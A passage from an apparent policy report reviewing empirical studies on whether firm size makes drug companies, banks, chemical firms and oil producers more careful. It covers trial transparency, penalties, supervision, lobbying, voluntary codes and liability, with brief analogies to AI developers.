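*Clinical trial transparency and data sharing among biopharmaceutical companies* (Axson, Mello and colleagues, 2021) leaves out universities, measures company size directly, and finds a more complicated result. It scored 42 companies that had won FDA approval for 62 new medicines in 2016 and 2017. It counted a company as large if it was among the 20 most valuable drug companies on the stock market, and 17 of the 42 were. The overall score averaged three things: whether results of trials in patients were public within six months of approval, whether the company met the legal rules for registering and reporting trials, and how well it shared data with other researchers.

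The median large company scored about 95% and the median smaller one 59%. The medians were 100% and 57% on the legal rules, and 100% and 20% on data sharing. But the two groups did not differ significantly in whether their trial results were public at all. Smaller companies had probably published many results in journals or on other registers without meeting the law's particular requirements. A moderate difference could also have gone undetected because there were so few companies.

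Most of the data-sharing score depended on what a company stated on its website. Companies earned points for having a policy of sharing data, explaining how to request it, setting a deadline, and reporting how many requests they had received and granted. Only the fifth component, the share of trials registered, was based on the trials themselves. Before finalizing the scores, the researchers gave each company 30 days to improve. Radius, one of the smaller companies, put a policy on its website and raised its score from 20% to 80%. This was a stronger commitment, but nobody had yet tested whether Radius would hand over data when a researcher asked.

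The large companies also had more experience of being scored, because the scorecard had rated them since 2015 and was including smaller companies for the first time. 94% of the large companies took part in checking the draft scores, compared with 21% of the others. The large companies' median score for data sharing had risen from 80% for medicines approved in 2015 to 100% for those approved in 2017. Outside scrutiny is a better explanation than growth for such a quick rise, and smaller companies might improve as quickly if they received as much scrutiny. The dividing line was also rather arbitrary, as it put Takeda, one of Japan's largest drug companies, in the smaller group.

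Axson and colleagues add that large companies' failings often came from trials they had taken over from smaller partners. A company that grows by buying others may therefore look less careful for a while, even if its own habits haven't changed.

*Commitments by the biopharmaceutical industry to clinical trial transparency* (Baronikova, Purvis and colleagues, 2019) looked at 69 companies that had each completed more than 30 trials. The 30 that ranked among the world's top 50 by sales had disclosed 76% of their trials, and the study's totals imply that the other 39 had disclosed 70%. Among companies that have run a few dozen trials, being larger seems to make little difference to disclosure. The researchers worked for the drug company Shire and a consultancy, so they may have wanted the industry to look good, but that gives no obvious reason to understate the advantage of large companies.

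In the same study, companies differed much more in their promises than in their practice. Of the top 50 companies, 30 belonged to at least one of two trade associations whose principles include publishing trial results. On their websites, 26 of these 30 promised to disclose trial data, and none of the 20 non-members did. But among companies with enough trials to count, members disclosed 77% of their trials and non-members 67%. Members included 23 of the 25 largest companies and only 7 of the next 25, so anyone who judged the companies by their websites would have greatly overestimated how much the larger ones differed from the rest.

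### Penalties at the largest companies

Large drug companies have a good record on reporting, but most have paid penalties for other illegal activities. *Financial Penalties Imposed on Large Pharmaceutical Firms for Illegal Activities* (Denis Arnold, Oscar Jerome Stewart and Tammy Beck, 2020) found that 22 of 26 large companies had paid penalties, totalling $33bn, for conduct between 2003 and 2016. *Research shows price pharmaceutical firms pay for illegal practices*, an account from Arnold's university, UNC Charlotte, lists the most common offences as pricing violations, kickbacks and off-label marketing (promoting a drug for uses that the FDA has not approved). GlaxoSmithKline paid nearly $10bn of the total.

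The sample contains no small companies, so the 85% figure does not show that large companies offend more than small ones. The share of small companies that paid penalties could be higher or lower.

Even a sample that included small companies would need a correction for how much each company does. Suppose every product has a 4% chance of leading to a penalty over the whole period, whoever sells it. A company with one product then has a 4% chance of being penalised, while a company with 47 products has an 85% chance of at least one penalty (1 − 0.96^47 ≈ 0.85), even though it is just as careful with each product. Small companies also have fewer opportunities to break the rules. A start-up with nothing on the market can't overcharge a government health programme or pay doctors to prescribe its drug.

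The penalties show that size doesn't make a company law-abiding. In theory, these companies' assets, famous names and many lawyers should have made them careful. That may not have been enough partly because they could afford the penalties. Spread over 26 companies and 14 years, $33bn comes to about $90m a year each. For a company with yearly sales of $20bn, that is less than half a percent of revenue, and illegal marketing can easily earn more.

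Arnold points out that most of the companies broke the law for four years or more, and infers that they did so intentionally. That is plausible for kickbacks, which are difficult to pay unintentionally. In other cases, a long-running offence may have started as a doubtful practice that staff came to regard as normal, as happened with flying the space shuttle despite damaged seals. Four of the 26 companies had no penalties at all, which Arnold takes as evidence that a large drug company can operate legally. It also means that management matters a good deal among companies of similar size.

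### Dropping weak drugs

A careful company also has to stop projects that aren't working. New drugs usually go through three phases of trials. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in many more patients. In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies with smaller, early-stage ones that had not yet brought a drug to market.

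The early-stage companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their Phase II results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers with only one viable drug are reluctant to give it up because the company may have no future without it, while managers with several drugs in development can drop one and put the money into another. Starting with worse drugs doesn't explain the pattern well, because small companies that judged those drugs as strictly would have moved fewer of them into Phase II.

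The pattern was stronger among early-stage companies with large cash reserves. Money let managers continue with a weak drug for longer, so wealth made decisions worse here. Having alternatives seems to have helped mature companies. A drug company that raises a billion dollars for its only product has grown in one sense, but its managers have as much reason as before to ignore a disappointing result. An AI developer whose survival depends on its next model is in a similar position, however much money it has raised.

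Continuing with a weak drug exposes patients to side effects for little benefit, but the study is a limited guide to safety because Guedj and Scharfstein measured the quality of investment decisions, not injuries. Large companies also buy promising drugs from small ones, which may improve the large companies' results and worsen those of the small ones.

### Faster approval without capture

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) shows that a regulator can approve an established company's drugs sooner than a newcomer's without wanting to favour anyone, so this pattern alone does not prove capture. In the paper's model, the regulator learns about a product as evidence comes in, has to decide when it knows enough, and responds to political pressure, including from patients who want treatments quickly.

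This could happen because of a company's record. Suppose the regulator approves any drug once it is at least 95% sure that the drug is good (odds of 19 to 1), and each favourable set of results doubles the odds. An established company's earlier drugs mostly turned out well, so the regulator starts at 80%, or 4 to 1. After three sets of results the odds are 32 to 1, and it approves the drug. A newcomer has no record, so the regulator starts at 50%, or 1 to 1, and needs five sets to reach 32 to 1. The newcomer waits longer even though the regulator applied the same standard to both.

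Approval times alone therefore can't show whether a regulator is captured. How drugs perform after approval is better evidence. In the example, both drugs are equally likely to be good when they reach the market. A captured regulator would accept weaker evidence from established companies, so more of their drugs should later prove harmful or useless. The extra delay can still keep newcomers out, whatever the regulator's motives. A good record is reassuring only if the company still works the way it did when it earned that record, which is doubtful after a merger or very fast hiring.

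### Which measures improve with size

Among drug companies, public commitments are what improve most clearly with size. Larger companies also perform better in practice on work that a specialist department can do for the whole company, such as registering trials and filing results on time, although experience and outside scrutiny probably explain much of this. They also seem better at abandoning weak drugs when they have others to pursue.

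There is no good evidence that large drug companies are more law-abiding than small ones in their sales practices, where breaking the rules brings in revenue and compliance depends on thousands of employees. These studies also don't measure the most important outcome, how many patients a company harms per prescription sold, and none of them follows a small company as it grows.

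## Banks and other financial firms: supervision, fast growth and lobbying

American banks report their assets, bad loans and profits to regulators every quarter, so researchers can follow the same bank as it grows. Banks of similar size also differ in how closely regulators watch them, how fast they expand and whether they lobby, so researchers can study each factor separately. Most of the research measures financial losses. A bank's bad loans hurt mainly its own shareholders until they threaten depositors or other banks, so these studies are better evidence of how carefully banks handle risk than of harm to the public.

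### Similar banks with different amounts of supervision

Besides checking that a bank obeys the rules, supervisors meet its managers, inspect its loans and privately tell it to fix weaknesses. They spend more time on large banks and on risky ones, so a simple comparison of closely and lightly supervised banks would make supervision look harmful even if it made them safer.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got round this problem by using the district borders of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Fed divides the country into 12 districts that have not changed since 1913, and supervisors in each district concentrate on its largest banks. At the end of 2014 the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26bn. A bank with $20bn would therefore get much more attention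 from supervisors in St Louis than in New York.

In the 2019 version of the study, Hirtle and colleagues called a bank top-ranked if it was among the five largest in its district or close in size to the fifth. They matched each top-ranked bank with two lower-ranked banks in other districts that had similar size, complexity, business and local market share. Supervisors spent about twice as many hours on the top-ranked banks. Between 1991 and 2014, the share of troubled loans was 0.48 percentage points, or about a quarter, lower at these banks, and their profits varied only 60% as much. The gap in troubled loans widened when the industry was doing badly. The top-ranked banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

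This is fairly good evidence that supervision makes banks more careful, since nobody drew the 1913 borders with today's banks in mind. It is weaker than an experiment, though, because a bank that stands out in its district may attract better managers or more local press attention, and matching on market share removes only part of that difference. When the researchers adjusted for conditions in each district, profits were still steadier at top-ranked banks, but the difference in the average level of bad loans became less certain. All three researchers worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which has an interest in showing that supervision works.

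The top-ranked banks were more careful, even though they were no more likely to have a risk committee or a chief risk officer and supervisors did not issue them significantly more warnings. They were similar in size to the banks they were compared with, so the extra care seems to have come from supervisors' attention rather than from more money or staff. An AI developer that grows without acquiring a supervisor who can look inside the company would not get this benefit.

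### Losses at the very largest banks

The matching left out the largest banks because no lower-ranked bank was similar enough to compare with them. The largest top-ranked bank in the comparison had just under $100bn in assets. Curti, Frame and Mihov's *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?* (2022) covers 34 large banks that together held 81% of the industry's assets in 2016. Larger banks had higher operational losses per dollar of assets. These losses come from failures of staff, procedures or computer systems, or from outside events such as fraud, and include fines and settlements.

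The 2020 version covers 299,673 losses of at least $20,000 each between 2001 and 2016, at a slightly different sample of 38 banks. Curti and colleagues took the losses from confidential reports to the Federal Reserve, which include many that the press never hears about. The average bank lost about $265 a quarter for every $1m of assets. A bank roughly three times as large as another lost about $107 more per $1m. By a second estimate, a bank with 1% more assets had 1.2% more losses, so a bank ten times as large would lose about 16 times as much.

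Failures to meet obligations to clients and badly designed products, which form a single category, accounted for nearly 80% of the losses. This category also explains almost all of the relationship between a bank's size and its losses per dollar. Large banks did not lose significantly more per dollar to fraud or to mistakes in processing transactions. As with drug companies, size seems to help least where cutting corners brings in revenue.

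Some of the extra losses may arise because large banks are more visible, and prosecutors and lawyers pursue them more persistently than small ones. Some losses also came from acquisitions. JPMorgan Chase paid more than $13bn over risky mortgages that Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual had sold before JPMorgan bought both firms in 2008.

Visibility is a less convincing explanation for how long the problems lasted. Heavy past losses predicted further losses at the largest banks but tended to predict lower losses at the smaller banks in the study. In the best-known example, Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, and in February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its governance and controls. The restriction lasted until June 2025.

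Curti and colleagues suggest that the largest banks lose more because they are more complex and because they expect the government to rescue them. To test this, they replaced size in their calculations with a bank's number of subsidiaries or its financial links to other institutions, and found that both were associated with higher losses. But large banks have more of both, so the results could reflect something else that comes with size. They also tried to rule out the effects of individual banks' peculiarities by predicting each bank's size from data on its three closest peers. This method doesn't rule out the effects of features that all very large banks share, such as attention from prosecutors. The study is good evidence that the largest banks have higher losses, but weak evidence that growing would raise a particular bank's losses.

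The data on operational losses are consistent with the finding about supervision. Hirtle and colleagues compared banks of the same size that received different amounts of attention, whereas in the operational-loss data, supervision rises along with size, complexity and other factors. The very largest banks are heavily supervised and still lose more per dollar, which suggests that supervision doesn't fully offset the disadvantages of their size.

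### Fast growth and later losses

Fast growth predicts trouble even among banks of ordinary size. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2017), in *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, sorted listed US banks by loan growth, using data from 1972 to 2014. At first, the fastest-growing quarter of banks earned more on their assets and set aside less for bad loans than the slowest-growing quarter. Three years later, they earned less and set aside more.

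In an earlier draft from 2016, Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied 664 banks with at least $2bn in assets. Shareholders in the quarter of banks whose loans had grown fastest over three years earned 7.4 percentage points a year less over the next three years than shareholders in the slowest-growing quarter. By the end of that period, the gap in profitability between the two groups was about a fifth of the average bank's return on assets. Mergers did not explain the pattern, and growth in assets other than loans did not predict poor returns.

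The same bank tended to do worse after growing quickly than after growing slowly. The researchers compared each bank with itself at other times to test whether the pattern was due to reckless banks also growing fast, and the effect was stronger in this comparison. Of the 596 banks in this part of the analysis, 256 had been in both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing quarter of banks at some point.

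Part of the problem is that bad loans take time to appear. Suppose 3% of all loans go bad two years after a bank makes them. A bank that lends $10bn every year will have $300m of loans go bad each year, or 3% of its new lending. A second bank lends $10bn in the first year, $15bn in the second and $22.5bn in the third. In the third year only its first $10bn is old enough to go bad, so it also has $300m of bad loans, but that is only 1.3% of its new lending. It looks more than twice as safe as the first bank, although its loans are just as risky. If its lending levels off, the figure will rise to 3% within two years.

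This delay would explain why fast-growing banks look good at first and then lose their advantage. It doesn't easily explain why they end up worse than slow-growing banks, so their loans were probably riskier. A fast-growing AI developer could be misled in the same way if it divided this month's reported harms by this month's users, because many harms take more than a month to discover.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues think the banks were sincerely too optimistic. Managers who knew their new loans were riskier should have set aside more money for losses, but these banks did not. Stock analysts also overestimated the banks' future profits. Managers might instead have hidden the risk to earn bonuses, but the researchers doubt that boards, auditors and regulators would have missed this for more than forty years. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because those groups would also have had to miss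 the banks' excessive optimism for that long.

It is also unclear whether growth caused the bad lending. Carelessness may instead have caused the growth, since a bank that lowers its standards accepts borrowers whom its rivals turn away. Fast growth is a useful warning sign for forecasting either way, but if carelessness is the cause, limiting a bank's growth might not make its lending more careful.

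Evidence on operational losses makes it more plausible that growth itself causes some of the losses at fast-growing banks. Frame, McLemore and Mihov found in *Haste Makes Waste* that faster-growing banks had higher operational losses per dollar of assets and more extreme losses, and that faster growth predicted worse losses in the global financial crisis. Their results from mergers were consistent with this. A merger makes a bank larger in one step without requiring it to relax its lending standards, although it may also bring in the other bank's problems.

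### Lobbying and enforcement

Regulators should eventually act against a bank that has outgrown its risk management, unless the bank has enough influence to prevent that. Thomas Lambert, in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (2019), found that US regulators were 44.7% less likely to take enforcement action against banks that lobbied. He counted only severe actions, such as an order to stop an unsafe practice.

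The draft, Lambert (2015), covers 1999 to 2012. It records 2,422 severe actions and 360 banks that lobbied at some point, though barely more than 1% of banks did in any given year. These totals imply that regulators took about 2.2 severe actions a year for every 100 banks. A 44.7% reduction would lower that to about 1.2.

Lambert's results suggest that the lobbying banks were worse run than the others, so better management probably doesn't explain why they faced fewer actions. In his summary for the Cato Institute, he reports that their risk of default was 12% higher and their return on assets was lower by almost half. They had expanded more aggressively before the 2008 crisis and had more bad loans after it. If lobbying reduced actions by giving regulators useful information that let them leave sound banks alone, the lobbying banks should have performed at least as well as the others. Lambert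 thinks regulatory capture fits the evidence better, but he accepts that information may also have contributed.

It is harder to say whether lobbying itself caused the leniency. Banks in trouble have more reason to lobby, which could explain why lobbying banks were riskier, but not why regulators took action against them less often. Lambert adjusted for each bank's size and financial condition. He also predicted lobbying from two factors that he thought affected enforcement only through lobbying, namely the distance from a bank's headquarters to Washington and the number of offices the bank had at the start. The number of offices is a doubtful choice, because regulators may treat a bank with a wide network differently whether or not it lobbies. The study shows that favouritism is likely but does not prove it, and the 44.7% figure is less precise than it looks.

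The number of formal actions is a poor measure of how strict a supervisor is. Hirtle and colleagues found that closely supervised banks were safer even though supervisors did not give them more warnings, so a clean record may mean that supervisors settled problems early, though it may also mean that they ignored them. Later performance is the better test, as it is for newly approved drugs, and the banks that lobbied in Lambert's study performed badly.

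Lobbying is a fixed cost that becomes easier to afford as a firm grows. Banks that lobbied spent an average of about $1.4m each in 2012. That is trivial for a bank with $100bn in assets, but it would be most of a year's profit for a bank that earned 0.8% on $200m in assets.

### How the SEC treated large and small brokers

Large firms may get gentler treatment even when regulators do act. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates broker-dealers, which trade shares and bonds for clients and for themselves. *Evidence from SEC Enforcement Against Broker-Dealers* (Gadinis, 2012) found that 40% of SEC actions against big firms targeted only the firm, compared with 10% for smaller firms, and that the rest also or instead targeted individuals. For the same violation and similar harm to investors, big firms and their employees were more likely to avoid court and less likely to be banned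 from the industry.

In the 2009 draft, Gadinis used every SEC action against broker-dealers in 1998, 2005, 2006 and the first four months of 2007, and treated firms listed on a stock exchange as big. He estimated the harm to investors from the profits the SEC made each defendant give up. He also read the cases in which firms had failed to supervise their staff, where one might expect big firms to behave better, and found the violations at big and small firms almost indistinguishable.

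Gadinis suspects that some officials hoped for jobs at the firms they investigated or at the law firms representing them. Big firms headquartered where officials might want to work received lighter penalties than big firms elsewhere, which supports this suspicion, though he calls the link tentative. Big firms may also have fared better than small ones because they had better lawyers, but the difference remained in cases where small firms would probably have hired outside lawyers too.

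The comparison includes only cases that the SEC chose to bring. If the SEC pursued big firms over minor matters because they were famous, but pursued small firms only over serious ones, lighter penalties for big firms would be fair. Adjusting for the type of violation and the amount of harm partly corrects for this. The results show unequal treatment in the cases that reached a sanction, but not how often big and small firms broke the rules.

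Leniency towards individuals could do more damage than letting the firm off with a small fine. When a large firm pays the penalty, the trader responsible keeps their job and career, while a trader at a small firm may lose the right to work in the industry. If people at large firms know this, they have less reason to be careful than people doing the same work at small ones.

### Silicon Valley Bank

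Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023 after fast growth, slow supervision and a successful campaign for looser rules. It took deposits from technology start-ups and their investors. When investment in start-ups boomed in 2020 and 2021, the start-ups deposited much of the money at SVB, which nearly tripled in size in two years.

| End of year | SVB's assets | Rules, supervision and risk management |
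|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $57bn | Congress raises the general threshold for stricter rules from $50bn to $250bn |
| 2019 | $71bn | The Federal Reserve loosens its rules for many banks above $100bn |
| 2020 | $116bn | Deposits from start-ups surge |
| 2021 | $211bn | A supervisory team for large banks takes over |
| 2022 | $212bn | Supervisors rate the bank's governance and controls as deficient |

SVB had only just passed the old $50bn threshold when Congress raised it. In 2015 the bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked senators to raise the threshold, arguing that banks like his posed little danger to the financial system. Many other mid-sized banks wanted the same change, so Congress would probably have acted without him.

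Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, published a review of SVB's failure in April 2023 that mostly blamed the bank's managers. They had invested much of the new money in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. In 2022, when the bank's own model showed it was taking too much interest-rate risk, they changed the model's assumptions instead of reducing the risk. The bank also had no chief risk officer for much of that year. Supervisors had noticed many of the weaknesses but did not insist that the bank fix them quickly. SVB still had 31 open warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

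On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8bn selling bonds. Depositors withdrew more than $40bn the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10. Other banks suffered runs that month. Hirtle and Kovner, who had studied supervision, attributed the turmoil to several causes, including poor risk management, weak governance and large exposures to interest rates, according to Starling Insights' *Assessing the Impact of Supervision* (2024).

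How much the looser rules contributed is disputed. Barr's review concluded that they had weakened supervision and made examiners less assertive. It estimated that under the older rules SVB would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022, so it would have had to change something before the run. But the Federal Reserve's stress tests in those years mostly assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis, so an earlier test might well have missed the problem. Other banks also benefited from the looser rules and survived. A single failure can't settle how much the rules mattered, but it does show that a bank can grow faster than its regulator's schedule for testing it, since SVB was not due to take its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024.

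The Federal Reserve has since loosened its approach again. Under a rule it adopted in November 2025, a large bank can count as "well managed" even if supervisors find it deficient in one of the three areas they grade. Deficient governance, which supervisors had found at SVB seven months before it failed, would no longer be enough on its own for a bank to lose that status. The Federal Reserve also announced in October 2025 that it would cut its supervision and regulation staff in Washington by about 30%. The study of districts suggests that banks become riskier when they get less attention from supervisors, but it measured the hours of examiners in the regional Reserve Banks, whose jobs these cuts do not directly affect.

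## Chemicals and oil: liability, voluntary codes and accidents

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster also hurt the reputation of other chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. In 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care and required every member to follow it.

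Since 1987, US manufacturers have had to report their plants' releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Researchers can therefore compare what chemical firms promised with what their plants released.

### A code without penalties

Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but no pollution targets. Members had to keep reducing waste, but each decided where and by how much, so a programme to save office paper could count. Every firm graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the code's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

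King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 1,500 chemical firms and their 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others in the same line of business that had a similar number of employees. In 1990, 130 of the firms belonged to the association. Members were larger than the other firms and concentrated more on chemicals, and business students were more likely to recognise their names or brands. Members also tended to work in more polluting lines of business, and their plants released more pollution than similar plants in the same line.

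Large, well-known firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, which may explain why they joined. Dirty firms may have joined for protection, since a member could cite the code after an accident as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. Anyone who took membership as a sign that a firm was careful would have ranked many dirtier firms above cleaner ones.

The code doesn't seem to have made its members cleaner. Before 1990, members and non-members reduced their emissions at about the same rate. Afterwards, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to firms that had not joined. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

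The researchers also measured improvement relative to similar plants. Members did worse on this measure, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each firm only with itself over time. Few firms joined or left during these years, so that test could not reveal much. The study is better evidence that the code failed to help than that it did harm.

### Fewer accidents but more pollution

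Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of the code from the effect of which firms chose to join. They relied on the fact that a firm normally joins with all its plants at once. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If political pressure over a plant in New Jersey makes Dow more likely to join, its plant in Louisiana is also more likely to become a member, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The researchers used such outside pressure to estimate how membership affects a plant. The method assumes that cleaning up in New Jersey doesn't make it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana, which is doubtful because a firm can copy its own methods.

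In the published study, which covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of lost progress. The draft covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee. It found no clear average effect in most of its calculations and an increase of 7–9% in air pollution in several. The size of the increase is uncertain, but neither version found the reduction promised under the code.

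The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. They counted only accidents that killed someone or hospitalized at least three people.

In the raw figures, members' plants had more accidents than other plants. They had 1.59 a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants, according to the researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The estimated reduction depends on a statistical model in which members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the code, almost four times the rate at non-members.

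The 69% reduction in the headline result is hard to believe. The same model implies that without the code these plants would have had 6.70 accidents per 100 plants involving chemical processes or breaches of rules related to the code. This can't be right, because it exceeds the model's figure for accidents of all kinds, which is 4.31. The main result is also statistically significant only by a lenient standard. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the code, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 30%. A modest benefit like this seems much more likely.

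If membership did reduce accidents but not pollution, it is probably because firms gain more from preventing accidents. A serious accident costs the firm money in compensation and insurance premiums. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that much of prevention consists of getting senior managers to pay attention, and the code helped by making chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers at regular meetings. Workers also have an interest in their own safety. Reducing pollution usually requires new equipment, and firms could legally release several of the chemicals, so the firm would pay for the equipment while its neighbours got most of the benefit. A voluntary code may help managers do what is already in the firm's interest, but have little effect when being careful costs the firm money.

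### What outside certification changed

The association gradually accepted that members should not assess themselves. In 1992 campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 members' plants with nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other chemical companies in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only 25% of the plants were willing and able to give the information. From 2005 the association required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems, and to renew the certificate every three years.

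Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, recount this history and examine accidents at 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010. Certification made no significant difference to accidents, and membership did not reduce them in those years either. Membership may have helped only in the code's first years, when memories of Bhopal were fresh, or the rest of the industry may have caught up.

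Pollution may have been different. Li and colleagues cite an early version of Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, as evidence that members reduced pollution more than non-members did once certification began. That fits the explanation based on who pays, because outside checks should matter most where a firm has little reason of its own to act.

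The US nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, could threaten members more strongly, by passing its assessments of them to the government regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox think this threat helps to explain why the institute's programme worked better. King later listed the threat of regulation and impartial checks among the features of effective programmes, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. These studies suggest that the effect of AI developers' voluntary safety commitments may also depend on who checks them and what happens to a developer that breaks one.

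### When Texas made oil producers post bonds

Small oil producers in Texas could once leave environmental damage behind by going bankrupt. In June 2001 the state passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond, which is money, or an insurer's promise of money, that the state can use if the producer doesn't clean up. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Firms could not choose their renewal month, so the timing did not depend on their plans.

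Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law to test whether the possibility of bankruptcy had made producers careless. The paper's online appendix shows that many small firms left the industry when the law took effect, while the largest fifth left at almost the same rate as before.

| Firms by size | Share leaving in the year before the rule | Share leaving in the year it took effect |
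|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Most of the production that small firms gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records. Among the smallest three-fifths of firms, 15.6% of oil and gas leases changed operator that year, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. Their best leases changed operator more than three times as often as usual. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks this may have done more harm than good.

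Environmental results improved sharply. Before the rule, firms leaving the industry orphaned about 16 wells a month in total, meaning that they abandoned them without sealing them, which can let methane leak or pollute groundwater. After the rule, this fell to about three a month. The number of orphan wells per lease fell by 65%, and violations of water protection rules per lease fell by 25%. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison.

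*Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that violations fell noticeably among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones. Better technology or a general rise in standards could have produced some of the improvement, but either should have affected both groups. The blowout figures are less conclusive because they cover the whole state and can't show which firms improved.

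This is good support for the theory of judgment-proof firms. Unlike a stricter liability law, a bond mainly affects poor firms, because it makes them pay in advance for harm whose cost they could otherwise leave to the public. Insurers also base premiums partly on a driller's safety record, as Shavell's case for compulsory insurance requires.

The study does not show that a producer becomes more careful as it grows. The small firms that stayed in business broke fewer rules without growing, and the industry's average also improved because some of the worst firms left. Even the larger firms were not large by the standards of other industries, since yearly revenue of about $1m was enough to put a firm in the top fifth.

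Before the law, the smallest 80% of firms had about three times as many violations per lease as the industry as a whole, and the ratio barely changed afterwards. These firms may have been less careful, but they also concentrated on leases that produced little, where the wells may have been older and harder to maintain.

Large firms may also look cleaner because they sell their worst wells. Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, and a buyer that later goes bankrupt will never pay. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman studied hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states between 1992 and 2023. Wells that earned little changed hands more often and were especially likely to go to firms with lower revenue. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that five years after a sale,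 wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than wells that had not changed hands. Those sold to small firms were the least likely to be sealed.

Some of these sales made economic sense, because a small firm with low costs can keep a poor well running longer. But a large firm can also sell a well it would otherwise have to seal, which improves the firm's record without making anyone safer. An AI developer could similarly improve its record by leaving its riskiest work to a smaller partner.

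Texas did not solve the problem permanently. A bond protects the public only up to the amount the state has asked for. Dozens of oil companies filed for bankruptcy in the state during the pandemic, and according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*, a campaign group warned that taxpayers would have to pay to seal abandoned wells.

### Rich parents and poor subsidiaries

A large firm can become partly judgment-proof by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary. The law usually treats the subsidiary as a separate company, so the parent doesn't have to pay for a clean-up that the subsidiary can't afford. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to hold parents responsible for the clean-up costs of insolvent subsidiaries. Some lower courts had previously made a parent pay if it had been able to control the subsidiary. After the ruling, a parent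 was generally liable only if it had run the polluting plant itself.

Suppose a parent company with $20bn owns a subsidiary worth $50m, whose plant may one day need a $200m clean-up. New equipment would lower the chance of this by 10 percentage points. The equipment saves the parent $20m in expectation if it must pay the whole bill, but only $5m if it can lose no more than the subsidiary. If the equipment costs $10m, the parent buys it only when it is liable for the whole bill, even though it is equally rich in both cases.

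Akey and Appel (2020) tested this in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, using the plants of 6,953 parent companies. They compared plants in regions where the ruling changed the law with plants in regions where courts had already protected parents, including plants owned by the same parent. Over the five years after the ruling, the newly protected plants increased their releases of toxic chemicals into the ground by 5–9% relative to the others. They also made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production methods. Output and employment did not change measurably, so the extra pollution did not come from higher production.

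The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries already close to insolvency, as the theory predicts. It was also stronger when the parent was listed on a stock exchange, even though listed companies have to disclose a great deal and attract more press attention than private ones. Akey and Appel suspect that executives' pay was partly responsible, since the increase came from firms that rewarded managers more when the share price was volatile.

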